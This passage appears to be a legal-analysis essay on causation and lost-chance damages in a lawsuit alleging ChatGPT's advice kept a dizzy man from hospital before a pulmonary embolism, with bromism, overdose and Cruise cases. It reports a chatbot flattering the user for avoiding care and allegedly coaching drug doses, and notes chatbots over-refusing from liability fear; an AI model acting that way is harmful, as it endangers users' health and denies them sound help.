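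No reported decision appears to settle whether an AI company can use this defense, and English cases don't bind a California court. But the defense would fit poorly with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. A company that relies on doctors to provide the real care shouldn't be able to avoid liability by claiming that the doctors would have been negligent.

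### If resting caused the clot

How often doctors miss clots matters only if the clots were already there to find. Winters's lawyers also allege that weeks in the recliner produced the embolism. If they are right, he might have had no clot without the advice. The jury would have to decide how much more he would have moved if ChatGPT had not encouraged him to rest, and whether that would have prevented the clot.

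Wachter calls the claim "clinically dubious" for an ambulatory patient, meaning one who can still walk. Calling Winters ambulatory may be too generous to OpenAI, since he was mostly confined to the recliner and on at least one day couldn't walk at all. The doctors who treated him also blamed his lack of mobility. But he was resting partly because he felt faint whenever he moved, so he would probably have spent much of June sitting down whatever ChatGPT told him.

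The timing is another difficulty, because his first dizzy spell came on 4 June, before he took leave from the church and settled in the recliner. If a small embolism caused that spell, as his doctors thought possible, the recliner didn't cause that embolism. The recliner could still have contributed to the much larger one in July.

A jury that can't decide between the two accounts could combine them. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the clots were already there in June, in which case better advice would have averted the crisis with probability 0.52. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that resting caused them, in which case better advice would have prevented them with probability 0.6. The overall probability is

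0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.55

The two accounts contribute 0.31 and 0.24, so Winters gets past 50 percent only if they are added together. *Schembri* gives some support for adding them, because Marshall's husband didn't have to prove how she would have survived. But the trial judge also warned that several possibilities don't add up to a probability merely because there are several of them. The sum is sound only if the accounts are mutually exclusive and there is real evidence for each number.

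### From a group's risk to one person

To show that resting caused the embolism, Winters's experts would probably compare how often clots form in people who rest for weeks and in people who don't. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of an illness, courts often treat it as the probable cause when an exposed person becomes ill.

Let *R₀* be the risk without the exposure and *R₁* the risk with it. The relative risk, *RR*, is *R₁*/*R₀*. If the exposure accounts for all the extra cases, its share of the cases in the exposed group is

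(*R₁* − *R₀*) / *R₁* = 1 − 1/*RR*

This is more than half when *RR* is above 2. In an example from Simons, a doctor's negligence raises a patient's risk of death from 30 to 70 percent. If the patient dies, there is a 40/70, or 57 percent, chance that the negligence was the cause.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that this formula can badly underestimate the probability of causation. It counts only the extra cases, and an exposure can cause illness without adding to the total. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 dizzy people who stay active develop a clot, compared with 20 of every 1,000 who rest. The relative risk is 1.33, so the formula gives a 25 percent chance that resting caused a given clot. But resting might have prevented clots in 7 of the 1,000 who rested, perhaps by preventing falls and broken hips, and caused clots in 12 others. In that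 case, resting caused 12 of the 20 clots, or 60 percent.

Timing can hide causation too. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people would develop a clot within a year whether or not they rested, but resting brings each clot forward by a month. A study that counted clots at the end of the year would find a relative risk of 1, and the formula would attribute none of the clots to resting, although resting hastened every case. An extra month might have given Winters enough time to see a doctor.

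A relative risk above 2 isn't conclusive either. People with undiagnosed clots may feel too ill to get up, so a study could find far more embolisms among people who rest even if resting were harmless. And even if resting raises a group's average risk, it may not raise the risk of everyone in the group.

Evidence about the individual, when available, should therefore count for more than the average. In *Wardlaw v Farrar* (2003), another English case about a missed embolism, the patient's husband relied on a statistic that she had had an 85 percent chance of survival. A week after her family doctor failed to refer her, another doctor sent her to hospital, but the treatment there didn't work and she died. That suggested that earlier treatment wouldn't have saved her either, and her husband lost. Winters's record is more favorable, since he survived a massive embolism after a hospital treated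 him.

The same principle could weaken Winters's case on the chance that he would have been diagnosed. UK Human Rights Blog's *High Court considers causation in clinical negligence* (2019) describes a patient whose delayed operation went wrong when the surgeon made a tear. The judge refused to assume that an earlier operation would have carried only the average risk, because the same surgeon would have performed it and made the same tear. If Winters would have gone back to the doctors who had dismissed his symptoms, OpenAI could argue that their record is better evidence of his prospects than a national miss rate. Winters could answer, as in *Wright*, that the court should presume competent care.

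### The chatbot, the patient, the doctors and the crew

An injury can have several but-for causes. Winters might have reached hospital in June if ChatGPT had told him to go, if his earlier doctors had taken him seriously, if the emergency crew had insisted, or if he had listened to his church. OpenAI can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the other causes, because according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant remains responsible even if another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

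An exception applies to what lawyers call a superseding cause. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* quotes a decision under which someone else's later act relieves the defendant of liability if neither the act nor its results were foreseeable. The crew's reassurance is unlikely to qualify. Clinicians often miss embolisms, so a company whose chatbot discusses dizziness with millions of people could easily foresee that professionals would already have falsely reassured some of them.

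California juries can still divide damages by fault. Suppose a jury assigned 60 percent of the fault to OpenAI, 25 percent to Winters, 10 percent to the crew and 5 percent to his earlier doctors, and found $1 million in economic losses, such as medical bills, and $2 million in pain and suffering. On a negligence claim, Winters's share of the fault would reduce the economic damages to $750,000, all of which he could collect from OpenAI. Each party owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, so OpenAI would pay another $1.2 million, for a total of $1.95 million.

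The crew and the doctors would share responsibility only if they had been careless, and there is little evidence of that. The crew may have seen normal readings and a patient who felt better. His earlier doctors saw him before the dizziness began, and even if they got his other complaints wrong, they couldn't have found clots that hadn't formed.

Winters's share of the blame is harder to judge. He was an educated adult who knew he was talking to software, and people who cared about him told him to go to hospital. But when he reported their advice, ChatGPT praised him for not taking it. OpenAI can hardly put most of the blame on him for following advice that its product kept telling him was sound. The case for reducing his damages would be stronger if ChatGPT had clearly told him to get help and he had refused.

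## Compensation for a lost chance

Under the ordinary rule of causation, a patient has to show that careful advice would probably have prevented the injury. A patient who loses a one-in-three chance of escaping an embolism because of careless advice therefore recovers nothing, even though that chance matters a great deal to them. Damages go from zero to the full amount when the proven chance rises from 49 to 51 percent.

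The rule is hardest to defend when it denies compensation to every patient with a given illness. Suppose proper treatment saves 40 percent of people with a certain cancer, and careless doctors leave 100 of them untreated until they die. About 40 would have lived with treatment, but no family can win a lawsuit, because each patient would probably have died anyway. Some courts avoid this result with a doctrine called loss of chance, which makes the careless party pay for reducing the patient's odds. The same problem could arise with chatbots if doctors miss an illness in more than half of patients. A company whose chatbot never mentions that illness could then argue in every case that a doctor would probably have missed it too.

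### Four patients

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy injured his hip falling from a tree, and the hospital failed to treat him promptly. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25 percent chance of avoiding permanent disability, and awarded him a quarter of full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award. It reasoned that the fall had either left enough blood vessels intact to save the hip or had not, and that because it probably had not, the hospital's delay did not deprive the boy of any chance of recovery.

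This reasoning could weaken a claim by someone like Winters, because whether he already had clots in June 2025 is also a question of past fact, even if nobody knows the answer. Whether a doctor would have found them is a hypothetical question, since no doctor looked.

The House of Lords returned to the subject in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Dr. Scott, a family doctor, wrongly told Mr. Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. According to the law firm CMS, the trial judge found that the delay had cut Gregg's chance of surviving for ten years from 42 to 25 percent. Black's *Ghost of a chance* recounts that he lost by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that a remedy was essential and that losing a 45 percent prospect of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55 percent one. Gregg was still alive when the judges ruled,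 about ten years after he first saw Dr. Scott, which made it harder to say what he had lost.

In the United States, the Washington Supreme Court had already allowed a claim for a slightly smaller loss in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983). A late diagnosis of cancer had cut the patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent (Pressman, 2026, *Probabilistic Tort Law*), a loss of 14 percentage points compared with Gregg's 17. The court reasoned that the ordinary rule would give doctors a "blanket release from liability" for patients who were already likely to die.

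The most influential recent case is *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 2008. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained to his doctor of heartburn and stomach pain for almost four years. The doctor knew that Matsuyama had an unusually high risk of stomach cancer, but didn't order the tests that would have found it until May 1999. Matsuyama died that October. The jury found that he had a 37.5 percent chance of survival when the doctor's carelessness began, and it set full damages for his death at $875,000. It awarded his family 37.5 percent of that, or $328,125, plus $160,000 for his pain and suffering. The court upheld the verdict.

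### Putting a price on the chance

The Massachusetts method is called proportional damages. Let *p₀* be the chance of a good outcome with proper care, *p₁* the chance that remains after the carelessness, and *F* the full damages for the injury. The award is

(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *F*

In the court's example, a doctor reduces a patient's chance of survival from 45 to 15 percent. If full damages would be $600,000, the family receives 30 percent of that, or $180,000.

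The trial judge in *Matsuyama* left out *p₁*, in effect treating it as zero, although the experts had put it between zero and 5 percent. At 5 percent, the award would have been $284,375, about $44,000 less. The defendants challenged the omission but lost because they hadn't objected specifically enough at trial.

Now suppose a chatbot tells a man with a blood clot to stay at home. With competent advice, he would have had a 0.33 chance of avoiding a serious injury, which was the earlier result for one visit to a doctor at the hospital ward's miss rate. The bad advice reduces his chance to 0.05, because he might still ignore it and find help in time. He suffers the injury, and full damages would be $1 million. The ordinary rule pays him nothing. Under loss of chance, he receives

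(0.33 − 0.05) × $1,000,000 = $280,000

The award shrinks as human doctors get worse at finding the illness. The next table uses the earlier assumptions that a well-advised patient has an 80 percent chance of seeking care and that treatment works 90 percent of the time. The first two miss rates are the ends of Maughan and colleagues' range for embolism, the third is the ward figure, and the last is invented.

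| Doctors' miss rate | Starting chance | Ordinary rule pays | Proportional formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.63 | $1,000,000 | $580,000 |
| 36% | 0.46 | $0 | $410,000 |
| 53.6% | 0.33 | $0 | $280,000 |
| 80% | 0.14 | $0 | $90,000 |

Each additional ten percentage points of missed diagnoses lowers the proportional figure by $72,000. Under the ordinary rule, most such changes don't affect the award, but the patient loses the full $1 million once their case falls below the threshold. In the first row's case, a court that accepts loss of chance would normally still award full damages, because the patient can prove causation in the usual way.

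### Careful doctors or typical ones

Courts also have to decide what to assume about the doctor the patient would have seen. The Massachusetts formula uses the patient's chance "but for" the malpractice, which removes the defendant's carelessness from the calculation but leaves open whether to remove other people's carelessness too. This matters a great deal for a chatbot, because when it tells someone to see a doctor, it has no control over how competent that doctor is.

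The figure of 0.33 assumes typical care. If a quarter of the doctors' misses were careless, using a competent doctor as the baseline instead would raise the award to $380,000. If half were careless, the same change would let the patient just pass the ordinary test, as in the earlier calculation. The patient could then claim the full $1 million, which is $720,000 more than the award under typical care.

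Typical care gives the company its biggest discount when it misleads people whose local doctors are worst, even though it seems at first to fit the doctrine better. The company is paying for what the patient lost, and he lost a visit to a real doctor who might have been careless. But, as in *Wright*, he can't sue that doctor for mistakes the doctor never had the chance to make.

It therefore seems fairer for a court to assume competent care when deciding what the company owes one patient. A regulator estimating how many injuries the chatbot causes should assume typical care, because that is what its users would otherwise have received.

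### Twenty-four states, but not California

Pressman counts 24 American states that accept some version of the doctrine. In the West they are Washington, Montana, Wyoming, Utah, Nevada, Arizona and New Mexico, and in the Midwest North Dakota, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Iowa, Illinois, Indiana, Ohio, Missouri and Kansas. The others are Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, West Virginia, Louisiana and Oklahoma. The list comes from a 2015 survey, which found that another 17 states had rejected the doctrine and nine had not decided. Since then, North Carolina's highest court has left the matter to the legislature, Hawaii's has applied its existing causation test to such cases, and Maryland's has again refused to accept the doctrine.

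California is not on the list. Its Court of Appeal decided *Dumas v. Cooney* in 1991. In 1984, a radiologist had noticed something in Kenneth Dumas's lung and recommended another look in three months. Dumas said his doctors never told him. They diagnosed lung cancer two years later, and a jury awarded him $321,400. According to his expert, Dumas would have had about a 67 percent chance of surviving five years without disease if the cancer was at its first stage in 1984, but only 33 percent if it was at the second.

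The trial judge had told the jurors they could award damages if Dumas would probably have benefited from a "possible cure". The appeal court ordered a new trial because the jurors might have placed him at the second stage and paid him for losing a one-in-three chance. It refused to relax the rules of causation or to treat the lost chance as an injury in itself, and said such a large change was better left to the legislature.

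The court also relied on *Simmons v. West Covina Medical Clinic* (1989), which is closer to a chatbot case because the uncertainty was about detection. A doctor had failed to offer a pregnant woman a test for the risk of Down's syndrome. The test had only a 20 percent chance of detecting the risk, so the family's claim failed. OpenAI could similarly argue that a visit to a doctor probably wouldn't have revealed Winters's clots.

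Later California decisions give him little help. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), the California Court of Appeal rejected the argument that a family can sue for wrongful death when the patient had less than a 50 percent chance of survival. *Uriell v. Regents of University of California*, also from the Court of Appeal, may be slightly more useful to him. It upheld a verdict over a late diagnosis of breast cancer even though the jury had heard only the standard "substantial factor" instruction, not a special one requiring "a reasonable medical probability". The standard wording may sound less demanding to jurors, but it doesn't let them award damages for a mere possibility.

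If these decisions govern his case, Winters would get nothing for the embolism, because the chance he lost was only 33 percent. Florida law wouldn't help him either, although he lives there, because the state's Supreme Court rejected the lost-chance doctrine in 1984. He could still recover for any lesser harm that better advice would probably have prevented, such as extra weeks of being too dizzy to stand. Schersei (2022) argues in *Give Me a Fighting Chance* that California should adopt the doctrine. The California Supreme Court could do so, because *Dumas* is a lower appeal court's decision and doesn't bind it.

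### Products and advice

Even in Massachusetts, Winters would have to persuade a court to extend the doctrine to an AI company. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court limited its ruling to medical negligence, and American courts have almost always done the same. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle* (1986), one of Pressman's examples, a contraceptive device raised the risk of pelvic infection from 3 percent to between 3.9 and 5.7 percent. A woman who developed the infection received nothing, because the device had not doubled her risk.

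The doctrine has older origins outside medicine. In 1911, an English court awarded damages to a beauty contestant because the organizers had not notified her in time for the final selection. American judges later allowed a claim against a ship's master who had failed to rescue a sailor overboard. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* are influential summaries of the law, suggests that several of the reasons for applying the doctrine to doctors might also apply to lawyers, though few courts have agreed.

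The Massachusetts court gave four reasons for treating medicine as special, and some of them apply fairly well to a medical chatbot. Patients often arrive with poor odds, and the doctor is better able than the patient to prevent the harm. Both could be true of a chatbot and its user. Patients also expect a doctor to take every reasonable step to give them the best chance. OpenAI would deny having promised that, but ChatGPT told Winters that he was already doing 90 percent of what a specialist clinic would recommend.

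The court's remaining reason, the quality of the evidence, is a bigger obstacle. Cancer specialists have survival figures for each stage of the disease, but nobody has comparable figures for people who spend weeks describing dizziness to a chatbot.

### Is the lost chance an injury?

Courts that accept the doctrine disagree about what injury they are compensating. Massachusetts courts treat the lost chance itself as the injury. The family must still meet the usual standard of proof, by showing that the doctor probably reduced the patient's chance of survival. Other courts treat the death as the injury and require less proof that the doctor caused it.

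Simons prefers to relax the proof required. If a lost chance is an injury, it is hard to explain why only people who later fall ill can sue. A speeding driver reduces the chance of safety for everyone nearby, but we don't expect the driver to pay pedestrians who weren't hurt. Simons would openly make an exception for policy reasons, as courts already do elsewhere. Many courts, for example, presume that someone would have followed a proper warning if the manufacturer had given one. If a court presumed the same about a chatbot user, it would treat the patient in the $280,000 example as certain to have sought care, which would raise his starting chance to 0.42 and his award to about $370,000.

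The disagreement also affects how much patients receive. Most courts subtract one chance from the other, as Massachusetts does. Simons thinks they should instead use the earlier formula for the share of cases that an exposure accounts for, with the carelessness as the exposure. If *R₀* is the risk with proper care and *R₁* the risk after the carelessness, the award should be

(*R₁* − *R₀*) / *R₁* × *F*

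Suppose a late diagnosis raises the risk of death from 30 to 45 percent, the patient dies, and full damages would be $1 million. Subtracting the first risk from the second gives 15 percent of full damages, or $150,000. But the patient did die, and the delay accounts for 15 of every 45 deaths among patients diagnosed late. Simons would therefore award a third of full damages, or about $333,000.

For the man with the clot, the two methods give similar results. His risk rose from 0.67 to 0.95, so he would receive about $295,000 under Simons's method and $280,000 under subtraction. The methods differ much more when the risks are small, as they are for most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 users with some complaint would suffer a $1 million injury even with good advice, and bad advice raises the number to 3. The bad advice causes one extra injury per 1,000 users,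 which costs $1 million. Under subtraction, the three injured users would receive $1,000 each, or $3,000 in total. Under Simons's method, they would receive a third of a million dollars each, so the company would pay $1 million in total, the full cost of the harm it caused. Subtraction would reach the same total only if all 1,000 users sued, including the 997 who were not injured.

Pressman also describes an argument by Mark Geistfeld, another legal scholar, that avoids both theories. Geistfeld points out that doctors owe competent care to very sick patients too, and that this duty means nothing if the illness always excuses the doctor. He would therefore ignore the illness when deciding liability and use it only to reduce the damages. Pressman replies that this still relaxes the standard of proof. But Geistfeld's argument applies well to an AI company that defends itself by citing how often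 doctors miss an illness. If those rates excused every failure to recognize a difficult illness, the company would have little reason to make its chatbot better at recognizing it.

### Partial damages in every case

Pressman would extend partial damages to all injury cases, including those over defective products. He would also reduce the award when the patient can already prove causation. If carelessness raises a risk from 2 to 10 percent and the harm happens, there is an 80 percent chance that the carelessness caused it, so he would award the victim 80 percent of full damages. Today such a victim normally receives full damages. Pressman found only one court that has explicitly adopted this reduction, New Jersey's Supreme Court in *Scafidi v. Seiler* (1990), and it did so only for medical cases.

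The two changes belong together because adopting only the first makes careless people pay too much. Suppose careless doctors destroy a 40 percent chance of survival for 100 patients and a 60 percent chance for another 100, and all 200 die. Proper care would have saved 40 of the first group and 60 of the second, so the carelessness caused 100 deaths. The ordinary rule awards full damages to the second group alone, which happens to give the right total. If each patient in the first group also receives 40 percent of full damages, the doctors pay for 140 deaths. If the first group receives 40 percent and the second group 60 percent, the doctors pay for 100.

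The ordinary rule's mistakes therefore cancel out only when a defendant's cases fall evenly on both sides of the threshold. That seems unlikely for a chatbot that often gives poor advice about one hard-to-diagnose illness. Under Pressman's plan, its maker would pay part of the damages in each case. But a patient with a strong case would receive less. The man in the first row of the earlier table would get about $610,000 instead of $1 million.

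Simons agrees that treating both sides alike has advantages but opposes awarding partial damages in every uncertain case because courts would spend too much time arguing over unreliable probabilities. Pressman thinks judges can decide case by case whether the evidence is good enough. He leaves open whether careless people would pay more or less overall.

### Paying the wrong people the right total

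The California Court of Appeal took its best objection to compensating for a lost chance from a Maryland case. In the example, 99 cancer patients each had a one-in-three chance of survival, received careless treatment and died. Proper care would have saved 33 of them. The ordinary rule results in 33 errors because those patients' families receive nothing. Compensating for the lost chance results in 99 errors, since 33 families receive a third of what they deserve and 66 receive money for a death that nobody could have prevented.

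The gap between the two rules narrows but doesn't close if we count money instead of mistakes. If each death is worth $1 million, the ordinary rule underpays families by $33 million. Loss of chance underpays the 33 families by $22 million and overpays the other 66 by the same amount, so its errors total $44 million. But it makes the careless doctors pay $33 million, the value of the lives lost through their carelessness, while under the ordinary rule they pay nothing. Someone who thinks the law should above all give each victim the correct amount has a reason to prefer the ordinary rule here, while someone who wants careless people to pay for the harm they do should prefer loss of chance.

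The California judges also feared that the doctrine would push doctors into needless tests and raise the cost of insurance. A chatbot company might likewise have its chatbot send everyone with a dizzy spell to hospital. Under the formula, a company doesn't pay for more harm than it causes, at least if courts use Simons's method and reduce the stronger claims too. The danger of excess caution, as with chatbots that refuse to answer, comes more from which mistakes lead to lawsuits, since a user who pays for an unnecessary scan will rarely sue.

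The awards can also look more precise than the evidence supports. In *Matsuyama*, the patient's expert estimated survival for second-stage cancer at 30 to 50 percent, and the defense expert estimated it at 25 to 40 percent. With damages of $875,000, those estimates allowed an award anywhere from about $219,000 to $437,500, even without a dispute over the stage. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court replied that a 49 percent chance is no more speculative than a 51 percent chance if the evidence for both is equally good. That reply is fair for cancer because doctors have followed large groups of patients.

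Compensating a chatbot user also requires an estimate of how likely he was to see a doctor at all. If the man with the clot had a 50 percent chance of going, instead of 80 percent, his award would fall from $280,000 to about $160,000. Without data on this, two honest experts could disagree by more than $100,000 about the same man's award. OpenAI could help by studying how often users seek care after its chatbot clearly tells them to.

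## What a single case can and cannot show

Without that kind of data, people judge medical chatbots largely by individual stories, and Winters's is among the most detailed. A story like his can show that a chatbot failed, and sometimes why, but it is very weak evidence of how often chatbots fail.

Even a perfect search would leave the rate uncertain. Suppose OpenAI checked every conversation for a year and found exactly one injury like Winters's. If such injuries averaged 0.025 a year, the chance of seeing any would be only 2.5 percent. If they averaged 5.6 a year, the chance of seeing one or none would also be only 2.5 percent. Any average between those figures is reasonably compatible with the single case, and the higher figure is more than 200 times the lower. Nobody has made such a search, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

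### Embolisms that would have happened anyway

ChatGPT has so many users that some of them will fall seriously ill soon after using it, whatever it tells them. If *N* people use it in a given week, and a share *r* of people like them develop some illness each year, the expected number who develop it that week is

*N* × *r* / 52

Tech Justice Law puts the number of weekly health users at over 230 million. Estimates of how common clots are vary widely, and so do the results:

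| Annual rate | What the rate counts | Expected cases per week among 230 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 per 1,000 | Clots in the deep veins or lungs | 4,400 to 8,800 |
| 39 to 115 per 100,000 | Clots in the lungs only | 1,700 to 5,100 |
| 18.5 per 100,000 | Hospital admissions for lung clots in Greece | 800 |
| 1 per 10,000 | Clots in the deep veins or lungs, at reproductive age | 440 |

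The top and bottom rates come from *Causes of venous thrombosis* and the second from *Management of acute pulmonary embolism 2019*. Some American estimates are higher. emDocs, a website for emergency doctors, gives 100 to 200 lung clots per 100,000 people, which would bring the weekly figure for lung clots alone back to between 4,400 and 8,800. CDC's *Data and Statistics on Venous Thromboembolism* says that nobody knows the precise number of Americans affected.

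Age affects the risk of a clot most. The yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000 in later middle age, Winters's age group, and about 1 in 100 among the very old. ChatGPT's users are probably younger than the general population, so the true figure is likely to be well below the top row. The risk also varies by country. The Greek rate comes from *Time trends for pulmonary embolism incidence in Greece* (Raptis, Gourgoulianis and colleagues, 2020), which reported that admissions rose from 14 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 30 in 2012. Some of that rise may have occurred only because doctors were finding more clots. In the United States, lung clots are less common among Asians and Native Americans than among white or African Americans, according to *Epidemiology and incidence* (2010).

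OpenAI's figure of 230 million users, as Fortune (2026) reported it, covers everyone in the world who asks any version of ChatGPT about health or wellness, presumably including people who want a stretching routine. Tech Justice Law describes them as people using GPT-4o for medical advice. On the other hand, people who ask about their health may be sicker than average, and OpenAI has since raised the figure to more than 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

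So hundreds or thousands of ChatGPT's health users have an embolism every week, and Winters being one of them is no evidence against the chatbot. But coincidence doesn't explain why ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in his recliner. Bad advice followed by an embolism is much rarer than an embolism alone. Suppose 2,000 health users have an embolism each week. According to the CDC, sudden death is the first symptom in about a quarter of cases, so not all of these users would have earlier symptoms to ask about. If half do, a tenth of those ask ChatGPT about them, and ChatGPT wrongly reassures a tenth of those who ask, there will be 10 such cases a week, or 520 a year. All 520 people would have a transcript that looks damning, though some of them would have stayed at home even without the advice.

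The same arithmetic shouldn't reassure OpenAI. If ChatGPT caused 20 extra embolisms a week on top of those 2,000, nobody would notice, because chance typically moves the weekly count up or down by about 45 (the square root of 2,000). Over a year there would be more than 1,000 extra cases, but even those would be hard to see because estimates of the normal rate differ by a factor of three. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

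### Which stories become public

People injured after following a chatbot's advice may go to a lawyer, and lawyers have good reason to prefer clients with severe injuries and complete records. Stories of people rescued by a chatbot's advice often become public with a company's help. Fortune's report on the launch of ChatGPT Health included the remark "I've heard many stories like this from people who are using AI".

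Most advice never becomes a story, whether it helps or harms. A woman who asks an AI about a swollen leg, sees a doctor that afternoon and takes pills for a small clot has nothing newsworthy to report. If a man follows bad advice and dies at home, his family may never think to look at his phone.

Suppose a chatbot's advice saves 300 lives in a year and causes 100 deaths. If one in five deaths becomes public but only one in 50 rescues does, the public hears about 20 deaths and 6 rescues. Suppose instead that the company collects testimonials and settles most claims privately, so that one in five rescues becomes public but only one in 50 deaths does. The public then hears about 60 rescues and 2 deaths, even though the chatbot is equally safe in both cases.

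The surviving records also make it hard to compare AI with people. Tech Justice Law's complaint quotes ChatGPT word for word and reproduces screenshots. It covers the ambulance crew's evaluation in one sentence and states that the doctors who saw Winters from 2022 onward "largely dismissed" his symptoms, without naming or quoting any of them. The crew may have urged him to see his own doctor, and one of the earlier doctors may have given him advice as poor as ChatGPT's. Clinicians keep notes, and the complaint quotes two from the hospital, but they write these notes themselves and rarely record their exact words to the patient.

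A chatbot's worst sentence stays on record, while a doctor's is usually lost. This makes AI look worse by comparison, but it also makes AI's failures easier to investigate and correct. ChatGPT sent Winters several hundred messages, and his lawyers chose which ones to print in the complaint, so a jury would need to see the rest.

### When one case is enough

Doctors usually treat an anecdote as weak evidence, but there are exceptions. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, described four kinds of side effect that a single well-documented report can establish:

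- The harmful material is the drug itself, as when a patient's stone consists almost entirely of a medicine.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers from aspirin applied directly to the mouth.
- A test demonstrates the damage, such as a skin test in which the patient reacts to the drug under ultraviolet light but not to either one alone.
- The patient has an infection, and laboratory tests find the same organism in the product.

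Hauben worked for the drug company Pfizer, which might be expected to resist the idea that one report can prove that a drug caused harm. He and Aronson added that even these side effects need further studies to measure how common they are.

Drug regulators have often acted on individual cases. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71 percent of the withdrawals it reviewed from 1953 to 2013. They were the main evidence for 85 percent of withdrawals in the 1950s but 35 percent after 2000. The review doesn't show that every withdrawal was right, since a regulator can mistake a coincidence for a side effect and remove a good drug.

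Winters's embolism fits none of the four categories, because examining a clot cannot show whether weeks in a recliner caused it. Cause is similarly hard to establish in mental illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported a case of psychosis in a chatbot user and noted that press accounts leave it unclear whether chatbots cause such illness or worsen an existing one.

### A poisoning and an overdose

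*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides much better evidence. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He recovered during a three-week stay.

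The blood test shows that he had a toxic level of bromide in his body, and his symptoms faded as it cleared. This is close to the kind of proof that Aronson and Hauben had in mind. The link to ChatGPT is weaker, because his doctors never saw the conversation. He remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, and they thought the answer had probably been about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

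The failure seems to have happened because the chatbot gave a reasonable answer to a chemistry question when the man asking it was planning his meals. A competent dietitian would have found that out before answering. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson directed a reporter to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness, but the man may not have thought he was asking for either.

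The doctors' small experiment resembles what pharmacologists call rechallenge, in which they give a patient the suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Rechallenge can be dangerous with a drug, but researchers can safely put the same question to the same chatbot model 1,000 times and count the dangerous answers. A single case can then lead to an estimate of how often the model answers dangerously, though only for that question and that model. This testing is possible only while the model exists. Winters's lawyers want the court to have GPT-4o destroyed or to bar OpenAI from offering it. Destroying it would remove the best means of checking their account, but a ban would not.

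The second case is a lawsuit, so its facts are allegations. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son's overdose* (2026) says that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. When he later asked about drugs, it refused to advise him and warned him of the dangers. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, the chatbot allegedly began giving him specific guidance. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* says that on the day he died, ChatGPT suggested a dose he hadn't asked for, failed to recognize signs that he was dying, and never told him to get medical help.

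If that history is accurate, it points to a cause within OpenAI's control, because the same user got refusals from one model and instructions from the next. But Nelson's questions may have changed too, and ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports that ChatGPT had stored information about his struggles with drugs. OpenAI could test these explanations by giving both models the same messages and stored information. Its spokesperson said that the version Nelson used is no longer available, which affects the risk to future users but not who is to blame for his death.

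Causation is also less certain than in the bromide case. Nelson died from a combination of alcohol and two other substances, and Tech Justice Law doesn't claim in its press release that ChatGPT recommended the alcohol. According to the press release, ChatGPT coached him to combine the other two substances, but according to the ABA Journal's summary, it recommended one of them to relieve nausea caused by the other. The full log should show which account is right and whether he had mentioned drinking.

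### Mistakes that clinicians rarely make

A company whose chatbot is accused of missing an embolism can point out that emergency doctors initially misdiagnose 27.5 percent of them. It has no similar defense in the bromide case, because the man's doctors thought it "highly unlikely" that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. Likewise, doctors' failure to recognize some overdoses would not excuse a chatbot for recommending the combination that caused one.

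The relevant human baseline is how often people make the same mistake, which isn't always close to zero. American doctors prescribed opioids together with sedatives so often that in 2016 the Food and Drug Administration required its strongest warning on both. Anyone who claims that no clinician would give a particular piece of advice should have to provide evidence.

Winters's case contains both kinds of mistake. Failing to suspect a clot in a dizzy man is a common human error, and how common it is is relevant to whether the failure was careless. But few clinicians would call him "incredibly brave" for staying away from the hospital, or guide him across the floor without telling him to call anyone. If OpenAI defends itself with figures on missed embolisms, it will answer only the complaint about the missed clot.

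A system that is safer overall can still make rare and bizarre mistakes. If a chatbot spares 50 people a missed diagnosis for every person it advises to do something absurd, a regulator should probably allow the chatbot and insist that the company fix the absurd advice. A student determined to mix drugs might otherwise have asked friends or an online forum, and their advice could have been as bad. That would weaken the claim that ChatGPT made him worse off, but it wouldn't make the advice acceptable from a company that had already built a model able to refuse.

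### A pedestrian and a cat

Driverless cars show how much one event can change. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because state officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

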